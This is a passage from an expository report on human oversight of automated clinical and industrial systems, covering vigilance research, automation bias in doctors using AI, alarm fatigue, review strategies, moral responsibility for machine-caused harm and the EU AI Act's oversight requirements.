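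Authority is more scattered in hospitals. In the care-management case, the manufacturer chose to predict cost, the health system chose the cut-offs, and family doctors considered patients whom the software had already ranked. Together, these choices meant that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place, although nobody had decided that they should. The OVISS researchers fixed the weights in their reward in advance. A hospital that adopted such a system would also adopt their view of how much a lower drug dose is worth compared with a better chance of survival. It would be sensible for a committee that includes clinicians and patients to examine that view first.

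A committee still can't decide for each patient which outcomes are worth the treatment. The AI Clinician's reward gives 100 points when a patient goes home well, and the same 100 points when a patient survives with severe disabilities after treatment they would have refused. Whether to accept that treatment is a decision for the patient, or for whoever may lawfully decide for them. A clinician can adjust a ventilator's oxygen range at the bedside to suit one person, but the AI Clinician was trained with a single reward for all patients, so giving one patient a different objective would mean retraining it.

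## Whether people can catch the errors of a system they watch

A bad objective or a faulty sensor does less damage if somebody notices it in time, and both approval and supervision by exception rely on this. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s. People are poor at spotting rare faults on a screen. They do better, though not reliably, when they review single decisions and can look at the evidence themselves.

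### Attention to a quiet display

In the Second World War, radar operators on long patrols missed submarines, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a person could keep watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this with a pointer that moved around a blank clock face, one small step each second. About 12 times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Those who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse. Telling volunteers immediately whether they had caught each jump also largely prevented the decline.

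Bainbridge concluded from such experiments that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That overstates the clock test's result a little, since the volunteers still caught almost three-quarters of the jumps in the second hour. But real faults are much rarer than the test's one jump every two or three minutes, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a tool among cluttered objects, as an airport baggage screener might. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did.

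Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic alarms to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Plants used to make operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators running the plant by hand find it easier to pay attention because they need the readings to decide what to do next, but they may still overlook a change in a reading they don't use.

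### Faults that good control hides

Suppose scale builds up in the steam pipe of the syrup tank, so the same valve opening delivers less heat. The controller opens the valve further, from 40 per cent to 60 and then to 90, and the temperature stays at 70 °C. An operator watching the temperature sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the tank starts to cool, when the fault may be weeks old. An operator working by hand would have noticed having to open the valve a little further each day.

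Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. This nearly destroyed a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific in 1985. One engine lost power, and the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached the limit of its control. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

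The same thing could happen with the oxygen device in the SAVE-O2 AI trial. If a patient's lungs were failing, the device could raise the flow from 2 litres a minute to 12 while the blood-oxygen reading stayed at 93 per cent. A nurse adjusting the flow by hand would know that the patient now needed six times as much oxygen. Bainbridge's remedy is for the automatic system to also monitor what it controls for unusual movement, so an alarm on the valve or the oxygen flow would reveal the problem early.

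Even an attentive operator who can see everything may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. If engineers can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more measurements and more exact criteria. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only ask whether the result looks acceptable. If the company bought the machine because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, the operator's judgement of what is acceptable is a poor test. Bainbridge called checking the machine in this way an impossible task. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI were in this position, and they would have been wrong to stop it.

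One solution is to make the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, but this gives up some of the computer's benefit. Bainbridge's argument is also weaker for errors that are easier to spot than to avoid. A nurse can see that a dose is ten times too large without being better than the pump at calculating doses. Software can catch that error too, though, so the errors left for people are mostly those that depend on information the machine doesn't have, as with the diluted blood sample.

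### Clinicians who received wrong advice

A clinician reviewing a recommendation has something to judge each time, so boredom matters less than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that they traced the problem to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip their own check most often when they are busy with other tasks.

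The best-known medical experiment, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, used mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each of 50 images looked, with a suggested rating shown beside it. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

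| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was wrong with their accuracy when it was right, so part of each gap comes from losing correct help and the rest from being misled. Even so, the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The simulated product also erred in 12 of 40 cases, which is worse than anything a hospital should buy. A better product would mislead people less often but give them less reason to stay suspicious.

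Doctors who know about the weaknesses of language models can still be misled by their errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors added in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for their reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20). Using the advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

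This trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It was worse in a simulated study of 223 health professionals cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, where incorrect AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below its starting level. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that the AI's explanations don't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong answers.

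### Doctors with AI and AI alone

A hospital deciding whether to keep a human check needs to know how the doctor and the AI together compare with the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases and let half use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, and also outscored the doctors who could consult it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials, one on managing patients and one on diagnosis. Doctors improved with AI in both trials, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either.

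In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors who treat skin conditions to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. Each doctor first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical texts. The doctor judged whether each cited text supported CORA's answer and could change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

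The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5 per cent of the 736 decisions. They also show where the doctors lost ground:

| | CORA right (644) | CORA wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

If the doctors are treated as reviewers of CORA, they caught 31 of its 92 errors but rejected 67 of its correct answers, mostly by sticking to a wrong answer they had started with. Their review therefore left 36 more errors than CORA made alone, though the doctors did much better with CORA than without it.

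Doctors gave up right answers more often when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one. In 48 decisions, a doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues suspect that a text on the right disease can look like proof even when it contains none. The numbers are small. The researchers also did not vary the citations, so something else about those questions may have misled the doctors.

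These studies all used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to record. That favours the AI, because the main argument for approval is that a doctor knows things about the patient that the AI doesn't, and in a written case the doctor has no such knowledge. But GPT-4 and the model inside CORA are well behind the best current models, which make fewer errors for a reviewer to catch.

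Review has worked better where the reviewer could examine the original evidence. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 in which a pathologist did harm by adopting its error. Diagnoses improved with AI more often than they got worse. Unlike the family doctors who order automated eye screening, the pathologists could examine the tissue and were trained to read it. The figures don't show whether the pathologists outperformed the AI.

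*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in real consultations, where a chatbot prepared information for specialists before they saw the patient. If the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it, but a program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. This is somewhat reassuring because the doctors were doing their normal work. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, so the test can't show that they would have caught its errors.

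### Five errors in 1,000 decisions

Suppose a hospital system makes 1,000 dosing decisions in a day, and 5 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 3 of the errors, and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 995 correct decisions, or about 20. The review raises the number of patients who get a wrong dose from 5 to about 22, because the reviewer misses 2 errors and adds about 20.

The review prevents 3 errors but causes 20 needless overrides, so it does more good than harm only if each prevented error would have done more than about seven times the harm of a needless override. That is plausible for potassium but much less so for a valve at Yokkaichi.

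If all mistakes are equally harmful, a reviewer with these habits helps only when the machine gets more than about 32 in 1,000 decisions wrong. A hospital could therefore introduce a check that helps in the first year but does harm by the third because the machine has improved.

Time pressure makes these numbers worse. A reviewer who handles 1,000 approvals in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each, even without breaks. An error comes up about once every hour and a half, which is the sort of rare signal that Mackworth's and Wolfe's volunteers missed. There is no reason to expect a reviewer at this pace to catch the 3 in 5 errors they might catch with ten minutes per case.

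Regulators nevertheless rely heavily on human review. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026), which argues that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can't also oversee algorithms. In an article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, similarly argues that policymakers should depend less on individual clinicians to check each AI recommendation.

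A second opinion on the overrides would help a little. In the invented hospital, the reviewer objects to 23 decisions. If a colleague spends ten minutes on each and judges nine in ten correctly, the colleague would reverse about 18 of the 20 bad overrides and keep nearly all the good ones. That would leave between 4 and 5 wrong doses that day instead of 22, which is barely better than the machine's result alone. The checking would take almost 12 hours of skilled work in total.

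### Alarm floods and alert fatigue

Supervision by exception avoids most of this work because people respond only to alarms, but it fails if there are too many alarms. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two or three seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood. One fault can set off hundreds of alarms because each affected tank, pump and pipe has its own, and the important one looks much like the rest.

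Under the industry's main guideline, EEMUA 191, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is manageable during steady operation. Many plants still exceed that rate. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) describes the Petromidia refinery, where operators routinely faced floods of alarms. Some alarms "chattered", switching on and off repeatedly, and others stayed on all the time during normal operation. Engineers used software from Emerson, an automation company, to find the alarms that produced most of the unnecessary alerts and to check proposed changes to alarm limits and priorities. The number of alarms fell by more than 95 per cent, which brought the refinery within the guideline.

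A cut that large means either that at least 19 of every 20 alarms were unnecessary or that the refinery removed some useful ones. Emerson sells the software, and the account has no figures on how quickly operators noticed real faults before and after the cut, which would show which explanation is right.

Hospitals have the same problem, usually called alert fatigue, in which staff who see many false alerts start to ignore all alerts. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues counted the alarms from heart and other bedside monitors in five intensive-care units in San Francisco. They found 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and of more than 12,000 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89 per cent were false.

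Prediction software can give staff more alerts to handle and still miss most of the cases it is meant to detect. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts for 18 per cent of the patients but missed two-thirds of those who had sepsis. Epic has since changed it. A plant can often redesign its alarms around known equipment, but a hospital's patients change every few days, and a threshold that suits one patient may produce constant false alarms for another.

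### Oversight after a system goes live

Software can also get worse slowly, for instance because a hospital's patients or laboratory methods change. This is hard to see when reviewing one case at a time, so somebody has to track the results over months. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

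Yesil takes this to mean that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", which goes too far. Papers about new software usually focus on how it was built and how accurate it was, so a hospital may have had oversight that nobody wrote about. Twelve studies are also a small sample. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of American hospitals, 58.1 per cent of which did some monitoring after launch in 2024. Most of these had no continuous check for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.

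Published guidance has the same gap as the 12 studies. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 publications on software that supports clinical decisions and found no framework with a role for clinicians in monitoring the software after launch. Technical staff can track accuracy without clinicians, but they may not learn that nurses have stopped reading the alerts.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy is selective escalation, in which people concentrate on the cases most likely to be wrong or dangerous. Suppose the invented dosing system can pick out 100 uncertain decisions that contain 4 of its 5 errors. The reviewer then has almost five minutes for each decision. If they catch 3 of the 4 errors and still wrongly override 2 per cent of the correct decisions they review, about 4 doses will be wrong that day, compared with 22 when they reviewed everything.

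Kristina Lång and colleagues tested something similar in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In their randomised trial, an AI scored the images, and only those with the highest scores got two readers. The first results, published in 2023, covered about 80,000 women. With AI support, radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so better selection explains only part of the increase in detection. At least one radiologist still read each image, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if nobody looked at the low-scoring ones.

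Selection works only if something can tell which cases are doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used other language models to flag them. The trial gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But people had planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to share them. Models often do share the errors they make naturally, so the light may stay green when ChatGPT's recommendation is wrong.

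There is weaker evidence for asking reviewers to form their own judgement first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which doctors deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before making up their minds. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and 15 of 23 still gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Answering first also makes people stick to their own mistakes, as many of those doctors did. A doctor who has to work out every dose before seeing the machine's saves no time, so hospitals could practically require this only for a few high-risk decisions. Bainbridge mentioned an early case of this problem, in which an operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to the workload.

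Airport screeners rarely see weapons, so software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. This makes targets less rare and provides the prompt feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers. In later laboratory work, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting errors avoids that problem if the reviewer learns at once that they were planted, but a hospital would have to ensure that no planted dose could reach a pump.

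Seeding also measures how good the check is. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 46 and 74 per cent, and the hospital can use that estimate in the calculation above instead of a guess. Nobody seems to have tested seeding in a hospital or a control room on the scale that airports use it.

Audits of random samples need the least work, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that checking afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks. But such audits, like those of Utah's prescription renewals, can easily miss rare errors. Auditors could learn more by starting with the decisions that staff overrode. Pulse+IT, an Australian digital-health publication, quotes a former chief medical officer of the national service Healthdirect Australia, who called the service's "clinician override feedback loop" one of the most valuable safeguards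 on its AI triage.

The evidence on how to run such monitoring is thin. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 sources, about two-thirds of which were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations. Two years later, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* still called for research on which measurements should trigger action. In the invented hospital, the most useful measurement might be the share of overrides that turn out to be right. From a share of 3 in 23, managers would learn that their reviewer was doing more harm than the machine. They could not learn this by counting the decisions the reviewer had checked.

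## What meaningful human control requires of those who set goals

If people who watch a machine often miss its errors, it may be unfair to blame them when one gets through. A reviewer who has 29 seconds for each order has little chance of noticing the one that will kill a patient. The people who chose the machine and its target had more time to think, but they may not have been present when the error happened.

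Moral responsibility is separate from the legal duty to pay compensation. It concerns whom a harmed patient can fairly resent and who owes them an explanation. A court can sometimes order a hospital to compensate a patient even if nobody there did anything wrong, and a careless person may never face a court.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. In outline, the argument is:

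1. People are fairly to blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't predict what it will do in a particular situation, and often can't step in.
3. So when the machine causes harm through something it has learned, neither its makers nor its users are fairly to blame.

Matthias contrasts this with ordinary products, such as candles. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible because you knew what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Similarly, a machine's maker hands control of it to the user by describing in the instructions what the machine will do. But a machine that keeps learning after the sale may soon do things that no instructions describe.

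Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The maker could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. A system that learns by trial and error while in use also has to make some errors, so the maker can't remove them all in advance. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

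Having an expert check every decision would not always close the gap. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check its answers, nobody would need the program. The same is true of the eye-screening software in clinics where nobody can read a retinal image.

Matthias's argument applies to fewer machines than it first seems to. Most of the hospital controllers in the trials follow fixed rules, and the company accounts of Yokkaichi describe engineers replacing one version of the AI with another, not a controller that keeps changing by itself. Even so, experienced operators there could not predict some of the AI's actions, so part of the problem Matthias describes remains.

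### Responsibility for the decision to use the machine

Many critics reply that people can be responsible for a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. Suppose tests show that an infusion controller gives a dangerous dose once in every 100,000 hours, and a hospital runs 50 of them day and night, for a total of 438,000 hours a year. The managers should expect about four dangerous doses a year. They can't know which patients will get them, but they chose to run the controllers. This may have been the right choice, especially if nurses working by hand would have given 40 such doses, but it is fair to ask the managers to defend it.

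Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because they don't guarantee that a machine won't make an error. But responsibility doesn't usually depend on a guarantee. Drunk drivers don't know whether they will hit anyone, and we still blame them if they do. In footnotes, Matthias concedes that a maker might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, and that society decides to accept some risky technologies for their benefits. With these concessions, the responsibility gap covers only the particular error, not the decision to accept errors of that kind.

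Organisations can also be responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgement about it and has control over what it does. A hospital can meet these conditions even when the relevant knowledge is spread among a dozen employees. But everyone may agree that "the hospital" was at fault while nobody changes anything, so blaming an organisation is more useful if a particular person has to answer for what it did.

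Sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident, and this was true long before AI. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. A patient's first allergic reaction to a drug may be a similar accident.

Ranisch and Salloch (2026) suggest in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* that networks of AI agents could make such cases more common. Patients might have to accept that "no one" is clearly accountable in return for more effective care. Some would probably accept this if the care were much better. But patients who are harmed usually want an explanation and someone to prevent it from happening again. A hospital can assign both duties to named people in advance, even for harms that would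 be nobody's fault.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to describe what would prevent a responsibility gap. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that humans should keep control but nobody had defined it precisely. A person's presence is clearly not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

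The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. One example of a failure is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Checking for tracking therefore requires asking what the system would do in different circumstances. The oxygen device in SAVE-O2 AI failed such a check when a poor signal made it raise the flow to its maximum. The clinicians' reason for giving oxygen was the patient's need for it, but the device was responding to the signal.

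The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design, deploy or use the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect others. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Control fails if different people hold these two kinds of understanding. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

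Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system continuously. Some critics of autonomous weapons wanted a person to decide on each attack shortly beforehand. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper procedure in deciding where and how to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control something from far away and well in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to know, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately and whether an enemy could tamper with it, and an order to consider these questions doesn't provide that knowledge.

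People can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of good judgement at the wheel, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots and the automatic systems that steer aircraft away from collisions. A pilot may have no time to correct such a system in an emergency, but should have checked beforehand whether it would let them do their duty. If the pilot made every reasonable check, responsibility may pass to the engineers or inspectors they relied on. Designers must make such checks possible.

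On this account, a doctor who clicks to approve 600 orders may have less control than a committee that studied the system for a month and never operates it. Control also doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is therefore guilty.

### What the person who sets the objective has to do

Meeting these conditions takes more than entering a number and leaving. A clinician who sets a blood-pressure target would need to know what the controller measures, which patients it doesn't suit and what it does when a sensor fails. They would also need to know who will step in, and whether that person will have the time and skill to do it. They should record the reason for the target, so that others can tell when the number no longer serves it.

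In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) discuss a proposal to write down the conditions in which a system should operate and the moral responsibility of the person who must intervene outside them. This resembles the "automation scope of practice" that Liu and Liu want hospitals to write. Tsamados and colleagues point out that the approach works less well in complex settings, where people can't list all the conditions that matter. Those conditions are easier to list for a distillation column than for a hospital ward.

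People who set goals have less to specify in a simpler setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it had a lane to itself. Similarly, a hospital could use a controller only for continuously monitored patients whose medical history is well known.

In a hospital, the relevant reasons include the patient's, so a controller that perfectly follows a clinician's target still fails the tracking condition if the patient would have refused the treatment.

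### Blame for the nearest person

After an accident, people often look first at whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

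One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the core, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the accident was "Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made serious mistakes, as Elish acknowledges, but other people had designed the control room, tolerated a filter that kept clogging and cut corners on valve tests.

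Rules can create this pattern before an accident happens. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Airbus had already found a problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly under its certification as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 worked correctly, so any failure had to be the pilots'.

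The person nearest an accident doesn't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed its manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong, except when patients said they felt pain. A few well-known accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly, but they suggest that a hospital should finish its investigation before it names anyone.

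*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about doctors. A clinician who has the final say over an AI's recommendation may draw off liability as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. The clinician didn't choose the training data and may not know, for example, that a diabetes system is less accurate for some ethnic groups. *Closing the AI Liability Gap*, by Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, adds that doctors may look negligent if they reject good advice and are the obvious target if they follow bad advice.

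Part of the burden is moral. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians often feel responsible for harm even when their organisation is at fault, and that some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from a mistake can help them recover, but learning is difficult if nobody can explain what the AI did. Lawton and colleagues propose that the AI predict the effects of each treatment and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. This would give clinicians a decision they understand, but it can't help with a controller that has to act every few seconds.

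### A stroke on the night shift

An invented case shows how these ideas work together. A hospital uses a controller that infuses a drug to keep blood pressure down after surgery, because high pressure can make wounds bleed. A committee has set a target of 110 to 130 millimetres of mercury for the upper reading. One night, the controller keeps a 70-year-old man at about 120. But his usual pressure is 165, and one of the arteries to his brain is narrow, so at 120 too little blood gets through. At two o'clock he is slow to answer the nurse, who sees on the screen that his pressure is on target and moves on. By six he can't move his right arm.

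| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Night nurse | The patient was slow to answer, and the screen showed a normal result | Could have called a doctor or stopped the infusion, but had 12 patients |
| Doctor who started the infusion | The patient's usual pressure and his narrow artery | The target, but the training had not mentioned this |
| Committee | Its pharmacist had read the maker's warning that such patients may need a higher target | Could have excluded these patients or made doctors confirm the target |
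| Ward managers | Each night nurse had six patients before the controllers arrived and 12 afterwards | The number of nurses |
| Maker | One target would not suit everyone | Could have made the controller ask for the patient's usual pressure |

The nurse is the most likely to take the blame, as the last person to see him before the stroke. With 12 patients, the nurse had an average of five minutes an hour for each, and the screen showed a reassuring result for the one thing it was designed to check. A very careful nurse might still have woken him fully and checked his speech, but not doing so was a small failing compared with setting one target for everyone.

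The system failed the tracking condition because the controller responded only to the pressure reading. The committee wanted to prevent bleeding while keeping the brain supplied with blood, but the controller would have done the same however little blood reached the brain. The system also failed the tracing condition, because the pharmacist knew about the danger but assumed that doctors would adjust the target, and the doctor felt responsible for the patient but assumed that the committee had dealt with the exceptions.

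The controller did exactly what its designers expected, so this isn't Matthias's gap. Between them, people in the hospital knew everything needed to prevent the stroke, so it is fair to blame the hospital as an organisation. Within it, most of the blame belongs to the committee, which had months to ask what would happen to patients like this one. The managers share it if they doubled the nurse's number of patients without checking that the controllers made this safe. The maker gave a warning, but a question on the screen would have been much harder to miss. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that the American Medical Association thinks accountability should fall on whoever can best understand an AI tool's risks and prevent or reduce the harm, and the nurse was hardly the person best able to do that here.

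Small changes to the case would change the verdict. If the nurse had been caring for two patients and the screen had shown the man's usual pressure, ignoring his slow answers would have been a serious failure. If no doctor could have known about the narrow artery and his usual pressure had been normal, perhaps nobody would be to blame, although the hospital would still owe him an explanation and good care.

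Suppose instead that the controller had learned from earlier patients to give the drug in short bursts, and one of those bursts, which nobody could have predicted, caused the stroke. The committee would still be to blame if it had let the controller learn on patients without limiting how fast it could infuse the drug. If the committee had set sensible limits and tested them, and the harm was still of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, there would be a real responsibility gap.

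### How much understanding is enough

The tracing condition is met by someone who is "in the position to understand" a system, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how strictly to read this phrase. A loose reading includes a committee member who received the manual and never opened it, while a strict one might require knowledge of a neural network's inner workings that nobody has. A sensible standard lies somewhere in between.

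A test would at least show whether someone understands the system well enough to use it. In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux, who studies human oversight there, imagined a company that gives its human overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and then ticks a box. Laux said that finding out whether the instructions worked would require testing the overseer afterwards, which is slow and expensive. The committee could have taken such a test in an afternoon. Someone could have described ten patients, including one with a usual pressure of 165, and asked the members what the controller would do to each and whether that was right.

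It is also unclear how well a system has to respond to human reasons, and to whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a robot in health care should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop, but they offer no scale for measuring responsiveness. The tracking condition also doesn't settle which reasons should take priority when they conflict. A surgeon may worry most about bleeding and a neurologist about stroke, while the patient may have his own view. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the condition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

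They also don't say how long one person's understanding counts. If their condition is taken literally, a single engineer who understood the controller when the hospital bought it and has since retired might meet it. A more sensible condition would require someone who understands the controller now and has the authority to change its target. If the only such person left a chemical plant, the plant could return to manual control until it trained a successor. A hospital could do the same only if its nurses could still manage the infusions by hand, which would be hard with 12 patients each.

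## Who is legally answerable when an automated process causes harm

The committee that set one blood-pressure target for every patient deserves most of the blame for the night-shift stroke, but a court might order somebody else to pay compensation. Two kinds of law apply to accidents like this. Safety law sets duties in advance, such as fitting a stop button or training staff, and regulators enforce it with fines or sales bans. Liability law determines who compensates the victim afterwards. A breach of safety law often makes the victim's claim easier to win.

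The European Union has adopted new rules of both kinds for automated systems, but most had not yet taken effect as of 5 December 2026. The United States relies mainly on older law, much of which varies by state.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 covers how suppliers design them. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

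- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

On a ventilator, the stop button would have to start the fallback mode.

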